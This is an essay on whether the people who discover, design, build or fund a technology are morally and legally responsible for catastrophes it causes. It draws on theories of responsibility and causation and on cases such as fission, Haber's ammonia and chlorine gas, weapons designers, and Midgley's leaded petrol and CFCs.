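# Are the creators of a technology responsible for the catastrophes it causes?

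## Creators, catastrophes and the meanings of responsibility

Since 1945 scientists, philosophers and lawyers have argued over whether the people who build a powerful technology are responsible for the catastrophes it causes. The question arises for nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, industrial chemicals and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). A catastrophe can always be blamed instead on the people who used the technology, the governments that ordered or permitted it, bad luck or, where a machine acts on its own, the machine.

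In *Technology and Personal Moral Responsibility*, Ryberg separates the question of creators' responsibility from research ethics, which covers matters such as the treatment of experimental subjects and the presentation of results. A laboratory can follow all of those rules and still produce a technology that does terrible harm. In *The Obligation to Act* (2021), American Scientist asked whether scientists and engineers are morally responsible, "both individually and collectively", for the uses of their work. Much of the difficulty lies in moving from collective to individual responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand point out in *Varieties of responsibility* (2018) that innovation involves many agents, which makes it hard to say which innovator is responsible for what.

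Some of the disagreement is about what "responsible" means. People who call a creator responsible may mean any of four things, and their opponents often deny a different one.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

In the 1960s the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and the philosopher Joel Feinberg each listed the senses of the word "responsibility". In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008), Gardner counts four or five senses in Hart's list and ten or eleven in Feinberg's. Many later lists derive from Hart's, including those in Tognazzini's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* (2013) and in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) by Porter, Ryan and colleagues. Four senses are the most relevant to creators of technology.

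*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to an outcome. It implies no judgement of fault, so even a storm can have it. Porter and colleagues deliberately require only that an actor be a cause, not the main one. Under their test, the actor's contribution must be a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. For example, a dropped match cannot burn down a barn by itself, but it can with hay and air. The match counts as a cause because the hay and air would not be enough without it.

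A person is *blameworthy* for an act or outcome if she is a proper target of blame for it. Van de Poel and Sand (2023) add in *Responsibility beyond Control* that she can be one even if nobody blames her, and even if blaming her would do no good.

*Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to prevent or reduce a harm, whoever caused it. Following the political theorist Robert Goodin, van de Poel and Sand describe it as a duty to "see to it" that something happens. The responsible person makes sure that some process is in place to bring the result about, checks on it periodically, and steps in when it seems likely to fail. If the harm occurs despite all this, the person has not neglected the duty.

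*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or to undergo punishment for it. Some liability is strict, meaning it does not depend on fault.

A person can have any one of these without the other three. Suppose a washing-machine hose bursts in a second-floor flat and brings down the ceiling of the family below. A guest had switched the machine on at her host's request and left for her train before the hose burst. She helped to cause the flood, but she did nothing wrong, owes nothing and is too far away to help clean up. The caretaker had no part in causing the flood, but shutting the main valve is his job, so he has a forward-looking responsibility and, as long as he shuts it, no other kind. The tenant's brother, who lives abroad, signed the lease as guarantor. If the tenant cannot pay for the ceiling, the brother must, though he neither caused the flood nor had any duty to stop it.

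Blame is the hardest of the four meanings to isolate. A man on the third floor hates the family and spent that morning putting a curse on their ceiling, fully believing it would work. He deserves blame for trying to hurt them. But he caused nothing, the law where he lives doesn't cover curses, and looking after the valve isn't his job.

He is to blame, however, only for the attempt and not for the flood, and that distinction matters for creators. Porter and colleagues hold that a person can be to blame for an outcome only if that person was one of its causes. They also make causation a necessary condition of liability. That is right for negligence, the branch of law they mainly have in mind, but not for every legal duty to pay, as the guarantor's case shows.

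The four senses also often apply together. Whitbeck (2004), in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, observes that a moral agent who causes a bad situation usually acquires some responsibility for dealing with it, so if the guest had still been in the flat, she ought to have turned off the tap. Scholars disagree about whether causing harm without being to blame can also create a moral obligation to repair it. Van de Poel and Sand report that Hart tied moral liability to blame, while the jurist Tony Honoré thought causing the harm could sometimes be enough.

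In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. According to Lima and Cha (2020), in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, Uber took on the duty to remedy the consequences. Only the safety driver was held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent but object that there were also well-documented engineering failures. Uber's payment and the driver's conviction left open how much blame belonged to the people who had designed the car.

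### When blame is fair

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually give two conditions for moral responsibility: the person had enough control over the act and knew enough about what they were doing. Lima and Cha use a more detailed list of five conditions: moral agency, causal contribution, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing.

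Creators seldom deny that they are agents. Engineers are competent adults, and the law treats firms as persons. Porter and colleagues count firms as moral agents too, in the weak sense that a firm's agency reduces to that of its members. Creators also seldom deny that they acted freely, except in wartime or under a dictatorship. An engineer who weighs up a project and joins it has acted on his own reasons, which is roughly what van de Poel and Sand require for control over an action.

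Lima and Cha single out causal contribution and knowledge as problems in the case of AI developers, because a system that learns for itself may break the chain of causation between developer and harm, and because its makers cannot fully predict it. Developers of older technologies raise the same two objections when they say that someone else directly caused the harm and that nobody could have known. Knowledge here includes what a person ought to have foreseen, so honest ignorance does not necessarily excuse a developer.

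Wrongdoing gets less attention than it should. Lima and Cha assume it, since they consider only wrongful acts. But with a dangerous technology, people may disagree about whether the creator did anything wrong. He can admit that he helped cause a disaster and that he saw the risk, and still maintain that the benefits justified taking it.

These replies differ in how much they concede. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes being answerable for something from being liable to blame for it. If I drive into your parked car, you may fairly demand an explanation before you know whether I was at fault. An excuse (the steering failed, though I maintain the car carefully) or a justification (a child ran into the road) can clear me of blame, but by offering either I accept that the damage was mine to explain. If I say that Jones hit your car, I deny that. By this standard, a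 creator who pleads ignorance offers an excuse, and one who points to the benefits offers a justification. Only the creator who says that the users did it makes the much larger claim of having nothing to answer for.

### Creators, direct responsibility and catastrophe

Here, a creator is anyone who discovers, designs, builds or funds a technology, or directs that work. The atomic bomb had creators of every kind. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were discoverers. Their experiments in Berlin in 1938 revealed that uranium nuclei can split, and they had no weapon in mind. Scientists and engineers at Los Alamos designed the bomb. The company DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for it. The United States government funded and directed the project, then used the bomb.

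Discoverers, designers, funders, firms and their staff probably do not all bear the same responsibility. A discoverer usually knows least about the eventual harm, while a designer may know a great deal but have no say over use. A funder may understand little of the technology but be able to stop it easily. Firms are the natural target of a lawsuit because they have money and lawyers and outlast most of their projects. That does not relieve the staff of a firm or a ministry of responsibility. Whitbeck, drawing on the philosopher John Ladd, notes that an official duty passes completely to the next holder of the job, whereas a moral one does not, and that an engineer keeps a professional responsibility to draw attention to safety problems whatever the job description requires.

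*Direct responsibility* rests on the creator's own act of building, and not only on a failure to control others. A company that sells DNA-synthesis machines without checking its buyers has failed to control others if one of them makes a pathogen. Its responsibility is direct if it was wrong to build the machine at all, or to build it without any means of screening orders. A state also counts as a creator if it builds a badly designed reactor itself, whereas licensing one is a failure of regulation.

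A *catastrophe* is a harm on the scale of a society or larger, such as a nuclear war or a severe pandemic. Some authors set numerical thresholds, which vary. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe by any definition, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never recover.

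The scale of a catastrophe affects which kinds of responsibility are useful. After extinction, nobody is left to sue, punish or forgive. Blame still has meaning, because van de Poel and Sand allow for judging it from an imagined later moment, by asking whether someone would be to blame if the event happened. For an existential risk, people can only ask this beforehand, and the answer is useful only while the creator can still act on it.

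### The question since 1945

The atomic bomb turned an academic question into a dispute among scientists about their own responsibility. The physicist Percy Bridgman soon rejected the idea that scientists answer for the uses of their discoveries, a view the philosopher Heather Douglas has since attacked. Others thought scientists were obviously guilty. In the early 1950s, F.C. Champion of King's College London called the hydrogen bomb "only one striking example of the prostitution of scientific research". Paldy (2015) reproduces the passage in *A Code of Ethics on Arms R&D for Scientists and Engineers*.

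Engineering societies began writing codes of ethics in the early decades of the twentieth century, but the American Physical Society did not issue its first until 1992. Whitbeck reports that this code dealt only with research ethics. She thinks physicists had seen themselves as practitioners of a discipline rather than as members of a profession with duties to outsiders.

Several people tried to fill the gap with an oath modelled on doctors' Hippocratic oath. Science News ran the headline *Hippocratic Oath for Engineers Urged* in 1966, and two years later the philosopher Karl Popper proposed an undertaking for science students that placed loyalty to humanity above loyalty to teachers. In the 1980s a London campaign gathered 19 initial signatories, including three Nobel laureates, as The Scientist reported in *Scientists Urged to Sign Ethics Oath*. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, describes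 a proposal that researchers append to every publication a wish that no agency derive military benefit from it, and ask those who cite the paper to do the same. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the bomb project before it was finished, called for an oath in his 1995 Nobel Peace Prize speech. The American Association for the Advancement of Science later counted sixteen twentieth-century oaths for scientists or engineers, most written after 1970.

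No oath for scientists became a general requirement for entering science, although the medical oath became a custom in medicine. The physicist Irving Lerch writes that many American scientists remembered the political loyalty oaths of the 1950s and wanted no more oaths of any sort. At a meeting the American Association held in 2000, critics objected that an oath might make scientists look good without changing what they did, that others could use it to suppress research, and that creating knowledge is separate from using it.

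The wording has another weakness. *Some Pledges for Scientists and Engineers*, published by UC Davis, reprints the pledge of Student Pugwash, an American student organisation. Signers promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment", and to consider the ethical implications of their work before acting. A scientist who builds something dangerous for a good purpose, after careful thought, keeps this promise. The pledge rules out malice and thoughtlessness, but most of the hard cases about creators involve neither. It also binds individuals, who rarely decide alone whether a large project goes ahead.

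### The two arguments

The strongest short case for holding creators responsible runs like this.

1. The creator's work was a necessary part of the set of conditions that produced the catastrophe.
2. At the time, a reasonable person in the creator's position would have expected harm of that kind, or would have seen a real chance of it.
3. The creator was free to refuse, to stop, or to build something safer.
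4. The expected benefits did not justify imposing that risk on people who had not agreed to it.
5. Anyone of whom premises 1 to 4 are true is to blame for the outcome, and the guilt of other people does not cancel this.
6. Therefore the creator is directly responsible for the catastrophe and blameworthy for it.

The strongest short case against runs as follows.

1. Between the creator's work and the catastrophe stands another person's free choice, or the behaviour of an autonomous machine that nobody chose, and the creator's responsibility ends there.
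2. While a creator can still turn back, nobody can foresee what a new technology will lead to.
3. Had this creator refused, someone else would soon have built the same thing, so refusing would have prevented nothing.
4. Where a creator does foresee a small chance of catastrophe, the benefits can justify taking it.
5. A person is to blame for a harm only if it traces back to his own choice, he could have foreseen it, he could have made a difference to it, and he acted wrongly.
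6. Therefore creators are not to blame for the catastrophes their technologies cause. They have at most a forward-looking duty to help to prevent them, and whatever liability the law attaches to their work.

The case against responsibility is easier to make than it appears, because if its premise 5 is right, any one of premises 1 to 4 is enough to clear a creator, whereas the case for responsibility fails if any one of its premises is false. But the defences apply better to some technologies than to others. When a reactor leaks because of a design flaw, the harm to people downwind need not depend on a third party's free choice. A legislature can also impose strict liability, which can require a creator to pay without proof of fault.

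## Harm done through other people's choices

Most of the harm that people have done with dangerous technologies depended on a decision made by someone other than the inventor. A president approved the use of the atomic bomb on Japan, and aircrews dropped it. Ryberg asks to what extent scientists are personally responsible for how the application of their results affects other people's lives, and he counts engineers and several other groups as scientists. His question leaves room for partial responsibility. It also points to a creator's first defence, which is that someone else usually chose to apply the result.

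That defence is premise 1 of the case against responsibility. By the ordinary legal test, the creator nearly always helped to cause the harm, so the defence can't rest on denying it.

### The but-for test

Courts usually decide whether a defendant contributed to a harm by asking whether the victim would have suffered it without his act. If she would not have, the act is a "cause in fact"; otherwise it is normally not a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the test appeals to people because they care whether a person made a difference.

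If everyone who makes a difference to a harm is a cause of it, too many people are causes. Michael Faraday discovered in 1831 that a moving magnet produces an electric current in a coil of wire, and generators still work on that principle. Leaving aside whether someone else would soon have found it, Faraday is by this test a cause of every death by mains electricity, including those in the electric chair. So is George Riebau, the London bookbinder who let his apprentice Faraday read the books that came in for binding. The encyclopedia has a similar list for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, which probably depended on timber in Scotland and on Henry VIII's obesity. Porter and colleagues use a broader test, which counted the dropped match as a cause of the barn fire. Lawyers value it for cases where two people independently do enough to bring about the same harm, but it also includes Faraday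 and Riebau as causes.

Courts therefore add a second stage, called "proximate cause", where they decide whether someone's contribution to a harm is the kind they should be held responsible for. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* illustrates the need for this stage with a doctor who negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The child conceived as a result grows up and murders someone. The victim would be alive if the doctor hadn't made the mistake, but nobody thinks the doctor is responsible for the murder. This is partly because so much time has passed, but mostly because the murderer decided to kill.

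### Hart and Honoré's limit

H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré built a theory on that intuition in their book *Causation in the Law* (1959). They thought the everyday idea of a cause contains a limit. People who ask what caused a fire are not asking about oxygen, though no fire burns without it. They want to know what was out of the ordinary, or who started it. Once they have traced the fire to an arsonist, they normally do not go on to blame whoever made the matches. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for both the search for something abnormal and the special place of human choice.

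Their rule is that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, provided the second intends to exploit the situation and the two are not acting together. The House of Lords endorsed this rule in *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), where a man had supplied heroin to another man, who injected it himself and died. The Lords held that the supplier had not caused the death, because nobody had pressured the man to inject.

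In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of English and American law, a later actor breaks the chain of causation only if he is a responsible adult or close to one, acts without coercion, and has a motive that the first actor did not give him. He must also be highly culpable, which usually means that he intended the harm or was reckless about it, not merely negligent. So if a technician releases a dangerous virus by mishandling a sample, her carelessness does not by itself clear the people who engineered it. The encyclopedia also counts legal duty as a form of pressure, alongside threats and natural necessity, so it is doubtful that a conscript who fires a missile under orders breaks the chain between the engineer who designed it and the harm.

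Courts do not always follow the rule even when its conditions seem to hold. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) discusses a police officer who fires at a gunman and kills the hostage the gunman is using as a shield. The officer acts freely enough to be liable for negligence in a civil court, yet criminal law still treats the gunman as a cause of the death. The article prefers Joel Feinberg's idea that the more predictable a person's reaction is, the less it breaks the causal link to whoever prompted it, even if the reaction was voluntary. How much pressure the first actor applied also matters.

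An acid attack in England shows how one person's act can drive another to choose death. The victim spent six months in an induced coma and woke to constant pain, but he hoped to recover. When his doctors ruled out recovery, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is lawful, and died by injection. *Novus Actus and Beyond* treats the attacker as plainly responsible for his death, because only her attack could have led such a resilient man to choose to die. The jury nevertheless acquitted her of murder and convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

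Few inventors push anyone like that. Most only make something possible, which is the best reason for applying Hart and Honoré's rule to them. An essay on John Gardner's website, also called *Causation in the Law*, suggests that we bear more of the risk of what we give other people a reason to do than of what we merely give them an opportunity to do. Faraday's work on electricity, for example, gave people an opportunity to electrocute others but no reason to do so.

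The same essay questions why a second person's contribution should reduce the first person's, a difficulty that people who use the defence rarely address. If a gangster hires a killer, the killer's part in the death is as large as if the killing had been his own idea, and his willingness does not reduce the gangster's part. Common-law courts usually hold everyone who made a substantial contribution responsible for the whole harm. Premise 1, that a creator's responsibility *ends* at the next free choice, needs an argument beyond the fact that somebody else is also guilty.

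### When the first actor stays responsible

Hart and Honoré said "normally", and there are at least three situations in which an earlier actor remains responsible after someone else has chosen.

One way to share the blame for harm that someone else does is to knowingly provide the means. A shopkeeper who sells a man a gun, knowing that he is about to kill his wife with it, is his accomplice. Hart and Honoré were reluctant to say that the shopkeeper straightforwardly causes the death, but he is still to blame. A creator can likewise share the blame for a harm even if no one shows that the creator controlled or influenced the person who did it.

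People can also be responsible for someone else's act if they had a duty to guard against it. In *Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a supervised trip to the coast damaged some yachts, and the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable. The officers in charge were there to supervise the boys, so it would have made little sense to excuse the department because the boys had done the damage. The law imposes no general duty to prevent harm, but it can impose a duty on people who created the danger. A laboratory that has made a lethal virus is in this position if a thief steals it from an unlocked freezer, at least where theft was foreseeable.

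The third is building something whose main use is harmful. Courts say that no intended consequence is too remote for liability, and *Novus Actus and Beyond* offers a reason. The foreseeability requirement protects people who had no reason to hold back, and someone aiming at a forbidden result already has sufficient reason to. But weapons designers rarely intend any particular death, only that the weapon will kill if somebody decides to use it.

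*Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), an exchange between Jai Galliott and the philosopher John Forge, discusses Forge's distinction between an artefact's primary, derivative and secondary purposes. The primary purpose is what the designer made the artefact to do, which for an assault rifle is to kill or injure. Stopping a fight by the mere sight of the rifle is a derivative purpose, because the threat depends on the power to kill. Holding a flower in the barrel to cheer up a barracks is a secondary purpose, which is purely fortuitous. Forge holds designers responsible for the primary purpose, and a soldier who chooses to shoot someone is using the rifle as it was designed to be used.

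### Fission and ammonia

Among discoveries that led to weapons, nuclear fission is about the closest to Faraday's case. Hahn and Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and could not explain it. Over Christmas 1938, Hahn's longtime colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split and released a great deal of energy. None of the four was trying to make a weapon. Getting from their papers to the bombing of Hiroshima took years of work by more than a hundred thousand people and a series of deliberate, informed government decisions. Under Hart and Honoré's limit, the discovery does not make any of the four responsible for the bombing.

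Otto Hahn, who co-discovered nuclear fission in 1938, was interned in England when he heard about Hiroshima. He told the officer in charge that he felt personally responsible for the deaths. He was right that he had helped to cause them, but it is hard to say what he should have done differently in 1938.

Meitner later refused to join the bomb project, but Frisch worked on it at Los Alamos. Before that, in March 1940, he and Rudolf Peierls had written a memorandum for the British government explaining that a bomb would need far less uranium than physicists had assumed. Frisch and Meitner had made the same discovery and the same politicians made the later decisions, so those decisions cannot be all that matters in judging the two scientists' responsibility. It also matters that Frisch helped describe a bomb to a government at war.

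In 1909 Fritz Haber showed the chemical firm BASF how to make ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air. Carl Bosch scaled the method up, and BASF opened the first plant to use it in 1913. Ammonia is used to make fertiliser, and by common estimates the crops grown with it feed between two-fifths and half of the people now alive. It is also used to make nitric acid, which is needed for explosives. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in the First World War, synthetic ammonia helped keep German guns supplied.

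Because Haber's process also had an enormous peaceful use, the decision to fill shells with its product explains much of the harm the shells did. But the same argument applies to his credit for the fertiliser, which farmers chose to spread as freely as the generals chose to fire the shells. Honoré defended this limit on responsibility partly on the ground that people's achievements would otherwise not be their own. A student who passed an exam would have to share the success with her parents, her doctor and whoever paid her grant. By that reasoning, credit for the harvests belongs to the farmers. Haber's admirers can credit him with the food without blaming him for the explosives only if he was aiming at one and not the other, and that defence rests on his intentions rather than on other people's choices.

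BASF's position changed in the autumn of 1914, when Bosch promised the government that the firm would turn its ammonia into nitrate for munitions. The chemistry was essentially the same, but BASF now had a particular customer, a government that was fighting a war and needed explosives.

Haber went much further. He proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders so that the wind would carry it into the enemy trenches. He recruited scientists, including Hahn, for the gas troops, and went to the front near Ypres to supervise the installation of nearly 6,000 cylinders. On 22 April 1915, after a long wait for the right wind, the troops opened the valves. The generals who approved the attack were acting on Haber's proposal, the soldiers who carried it out were under orders, and Haber was working with both. His case therefore meets none of Hart and Honoré's conditions for someone else's action to relieve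 the first actor of responsibility.

Haber, though, was close to being an officer in command at Ypres. A designer who only supplies an army is harder to judge. In the 1970s the Canadian artillery engineer Gerald Bull helped South Africa develop a long-range howitzer. He also supplied the country with shells, for which he later went to prison in the United States. The South African army used guns of his design in Angola. Bull gave no orders there and could not have stopped the guns from being fired, but he had known who his customer was and whom it was fighting.

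Forge contrasts Bull with Paul Mauser, whose 1898 rifle was still the standard German infantry weapon at the start of the Second World War. Mobile killing squads used it to murder at least a million people in the Soviet Union. In Galliott and Forge, Forge says that nobody can hold Mauser responsible for these murders. His test is whether the designer had reason to believe that the weapon would be used in the conflict in which the killings took place. Bull had every reason to believe this, but Mauser, who died in 1914, had none.

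The test could make some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb responsible for Hiroshima, a conclusion Forge does not seem to want. Alongside Mauser, he names Frisch, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, and says it would be wrong to hold them responsible for Hiroshima merely because they had worked on the bomb. But the United States was already at war with Japan when Los Alamos opened, and after Germany surrendered in May 1945, Japan was the only enemy left against which scientists still working there could expect the bomb to be used.

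### Forge's case against weapons research

Forge's main claim, which he defends in his exchange with Galliott, is that designing weapons is always wrong. This claim does not depend on tracing any particular killing to a designer.

1. A designer is responsible for the primary purpose of what she designs.
2. The primary purpose of a weapon is to kill or otherwise harm, so anyone who designs one is responsible for providing a means to harm.
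3. Harming is wrong unless it prevents at least as much harm, and the same goes for providing a means to harm.
4. Other people can reproduce a design many times, in places and decades that the designer knows nothing about, so she can never have good reason to believe that it will have only justified uses.
5. Therefore it is always wrong to design weapons.

Galliott objects that this would condemn cars, which also kill people. Forge has a good answer in premise 2. A terrorist who drives a truck into a crowd is using it for a secondary purpose, so its designer is not responsible. But this answer narrows the argument so that it no longer applies to reactors, industrial chemicals or viruses engineered for vaccine research. Killing is not the primary purpose of any of these, though any of them could cause a catastrophe.

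Self-defence and deterrence are possible grounds for objecting to premise 3. Forge accepts that using weapons to defend people or deter an attack might be justified, but he denies that a designer can build weapons for those uses alone. In an earlier paper, *The Morality of weapons research*, he holds that no weapon is inherently defensive. A tank that can stop an invasion can also be used in one, and a bomb deters only because it can destroy a city.

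The Frisch-Peierls memorandum of 1940 warned that a uranium bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians and that this might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. Frisch and Peierls thought the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one. In 1945 the United States used two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no atomic weapons.

The weak point is premise 4. The test in premise 3 is whether a weapon will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. Premise 4 establishes only that some of its uses will be unjustified, and a weapon could have many unjustified uses and still prevent far more harm than it caused. Forge's own example is the Soviet T-34 tank. He says that supplying it for the war against Germany was altogether justified, but that using tanks of the same design against the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian revolution of 1956 was not. Those crackdowns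 killed thousands of people at most, while the German invasion of the Soviet Union killed more than twenty million, so the T-34 very probably passes the test in premise 3 over its whole history.

Forge could reasonably reply that the designers could not have known this. They designed the tank in the late 1930s for Stalin's government, which joined Germany in attacking Poland in 1939 and then attacked Finland on its own. A reasonable engineer in Kharkov could well have expected the tank to do more harm than good. But premise 4 supports the conclusion only if no designer could have good grounds for expecting a weapon to prevent more harm than it causes, and an argument about one buyer does not show that.

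Galliott, by contrast, thinks engineers who can make weapons safer have some obligation to do so, for instance by building a missile that recognises a Red Cross symbol and aborts the strike. If they withdraw, less reputable manufacturers may take over the work. Forge answers that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy, and that if everyone accepted a ban there would be no such weapons. The second answer doesn't help an engineer whose country faces an armed neighbour that has not accepted a ban. His reply then depends on the first answer, which is hard to believe. If an engineer could make a missile spare hospitals without sacrificing anything, and refused because she wanted no part in making weapons, most people would blame her for at least some of the deaths.

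Galliott also goes too far when he suggests that a designer may be wrong to refuse work that the public has endorsed and requires of him, and that politicians are responsible when the public does not endorse a war. This would make the designer little more than a tool of the state. Bull's customer was also an elected government, but most of the country's population could not vote.

Galliott also objects that Forge's account is all or nothing. Forge replies that responsibility does not come in degrees but blame does, so he can hold a designer responsible and still blame the person who fired the weapon much more. His earlier paper took a milder view, treating the duty not to provide the means to harm as less than absolute. That view is easier to defend because it requires the designer to justify her work but allows that she might sometimes be able to.

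### What keeps responsibility with the creator

The cases differ in how specific the design was, how close the creator was to its use, and whether he could still do anything about it. Each of these differences affects his responsibility in a different way.

How specific a technology's purpose is determines what kind of harm its creator answers for. Ammonia can be used for many good and bad purposes, so its users' choice explains much of the result, whereas a howitzer leaves its users only a choice of targets. The howitzer's designer is responsible for adding another means of killing people, and has to justify that even if nobody ever fires it. But the weapon's specific purpose alone does not make the designer responsible for each later massacre, which is why Mauser can answer for the rifle without answering for the killing squads.

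For a particular harm, closeness matters more. Closeness depends more on what the creator knows about who will use the technology, and for what, than on time or distance. Bull was an ocean away from Angola, but he knew his customer and the war it was fighting. Mauser could not have known as much about 1941. Closeness can also make up for a lack of specificity, as it did when BASF agreed to supply nitrate to an army at war.

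Continuing control matters because it gives the creator choices of his own after the invention exists. Haber could have argued against the attack on any of the days he spent waiting for the wind. A firm that can stop deliveries, withdraw a product or shut it down remotely also has such choices, so it cannot claim that events were beyond its control once a customer took over. A discoverer cannot withdraw a discovery after publishing it, and Hahn could not have undone the discovery of nuclear fission after 1939.

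Premise 1 is therefore true of most discoverers but false of many designers, firms and funders. The American and Soviet designers of the hydrogen bomb could foresee the particular harm it might do almost as well as the kind of harm. They knew which government would own it, which country it would be aimed at, and which war they were preparing for. If that war had come, they could not have claimed, as Mauser could, that somebody had used their work in a way they had no reason to expect.

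## What creators could have foreseen

The designers of the hydrogen bomb knew what they were making and for whom. Many other creators have said, sometimes truthfully, that they had no idea what their work would lead to. Premise 2 of the case against responsibility is a general version of this claim, that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do while its creator can still turn back. If this is true, creators do not meet the knowledge condition for blame.

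That condition excuses fewer people than it seems to, because a person can be to blame for not knowing. Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, uses Joel Feinberg's definitions, under which someone who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk is reckless and someone who creates one "unknowingly but faultily" is negligent. Her example is a person who sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush. If he never thinks about how to control the fire, and it spreads to the neighbour's land, he is negligent. If he knows it may spread, decides not to care and lights it anyway, he is reckless.

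Suppose the fire sets off a gas pipe under the field. If the pipe is on no map, the man's ignorance is innocent and he is not to blame for the explosion. But if it is on a map that anyone about to burn a field would check, he should have known about it, and his ignorance is culpable. Culpable ignorance is a common form of negligence. Feinberg adds others, including hasty assessment, honest bad judgement and wilful blindness to the size of a risk. Wilful blindness is close to recklessness, since people seldom avoid looking unless they suspect what they would see.

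Expert disagreement at the time is a weak excuse, because a creator need only have seen a real chance of that kind of harm. If competent people are arguing over whether a product is poisonous, its maker has been warned that it may be.

### Midgley's two inventions

As an engineer at General Motors, Thomas Midgley invented leaded petrol and, about seven years later, led the work that produced the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerant. He could have known far more about the dangers of leaded petrol than about those of CFCs.

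In December 1921 Midgley found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel burns in damaging bursts. Chemists had known the compound since the 1850s, and physicians had known for much longer that lead is poisonous. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned his superiors that lead from exhausts might threaten public health on busy streets. That December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked Pierre du Pont, the chairman of General Motors, about the danger. Midgley replied that the company had considered the matter seriously. He admitted that it had no experimental data, but he expected the streets to contain too little lead to detect. Within weeks he left for Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

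Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to concentrated tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill, some of them with violent delusions. Midgley then washed his hands in the compound in front of reporters and breathed its vapour for about a minute. At a conference called by the Surgeon General in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson and Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, argued against putting lead in petrol. The manufacturer suspended sales while a government committee examined about 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 the committee reported that it had found no good grounds for a ban, though it wanted the studies to continue. Sales resumed, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

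Midgley couldn't have predicted everything that leaded petrol did. Researchers took another half-century to establish that it harmed children's brains at levels doctors had considered normal. But Clark had warned of the same kind of harm as chronic lead poisoning from exhaust before the first gallon was sold. The committee's report doesn't excuse the launch either, because it came three years afterwards. Midgley put the product on the market after telling the Surgeon General that nobody had measured the risk, and he knew that alcohol also stopped knocking. He was negligent at least. Whether he was reckless depends partly on whether better engines justified the risk, but after his own illness he could not say he was unaware of it. His superiors at General Motors received the same warnings and had the money for long-term tests, so they have no better excuse.

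CFCs were developed to solve a safety problem. Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928 General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked Midgley to find a safer refrigerant. He and his colleagues soon made dichlorodifluoromethane, which is not flammable and, in ordinary use, not toxic. In 1930 he demonstrated both properties to the American Chemical Society by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it.

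Only the demonstration with the candle was useful evidence, although the two look alike. People feared that a refrigerant would burn or suffocate them, and inhaling the gas and breathing it out over a candle provided evidence on both. Critics of leaded petrol feared slow poisoning over years, and breathing the vapour for a minute provides no evidence about that.

Nobody warned Midgley that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. In 1930 the geophysicist Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how sunlight creates and destroys ozone high in the atmosphere, and it did not include chlorine. James Lovelock, who first measured CFCs in the open air, wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published the argument that proved him wrong. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks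 them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. If the leading expert on CFCs in the air missed this in 1973, Midgley, who died in 1944, was not at fault for missing it in 1928.

Premise 2 is therefore true of CFCs, at least for their inventor, and false of leaded petrol. It fails as a general rule.

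### What the CFC manufacturers owed

The manufacturers of CFCs were still in business in 1974 and could not plead ignorance after that. DuPont, the largest of them, told Congress that year that it would stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. It repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements in 1975.

DuPont's promise set the wrong test, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for fifty to a hundred years or more. A manufacturer that waits for proof has committed people to decades of damage by the time proof arrives. A firm still can't be obliged to close a factory whenever two chemists publish a worrying paper. Refrigeration keeps food and medicines safe, and in 1974 the argument rested on laboratory chemistry and calculation, not on measured ozone loss. But even before there was proof, the manufacturers had a duty to support open research, put an early end to uses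 that hardly mattered, and search seriously for substitutes.

CFC manufacturers paid for independent research, and one customer, the household-products firm Johnson Wax, gave up CFC sprays in 1975, before the law required it. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. DuPont looked for substitutes but scaled the work back around 1980, when the threat of further regulation receded. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which DuPont supported. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman still told senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel organised by NASA reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, and DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production.

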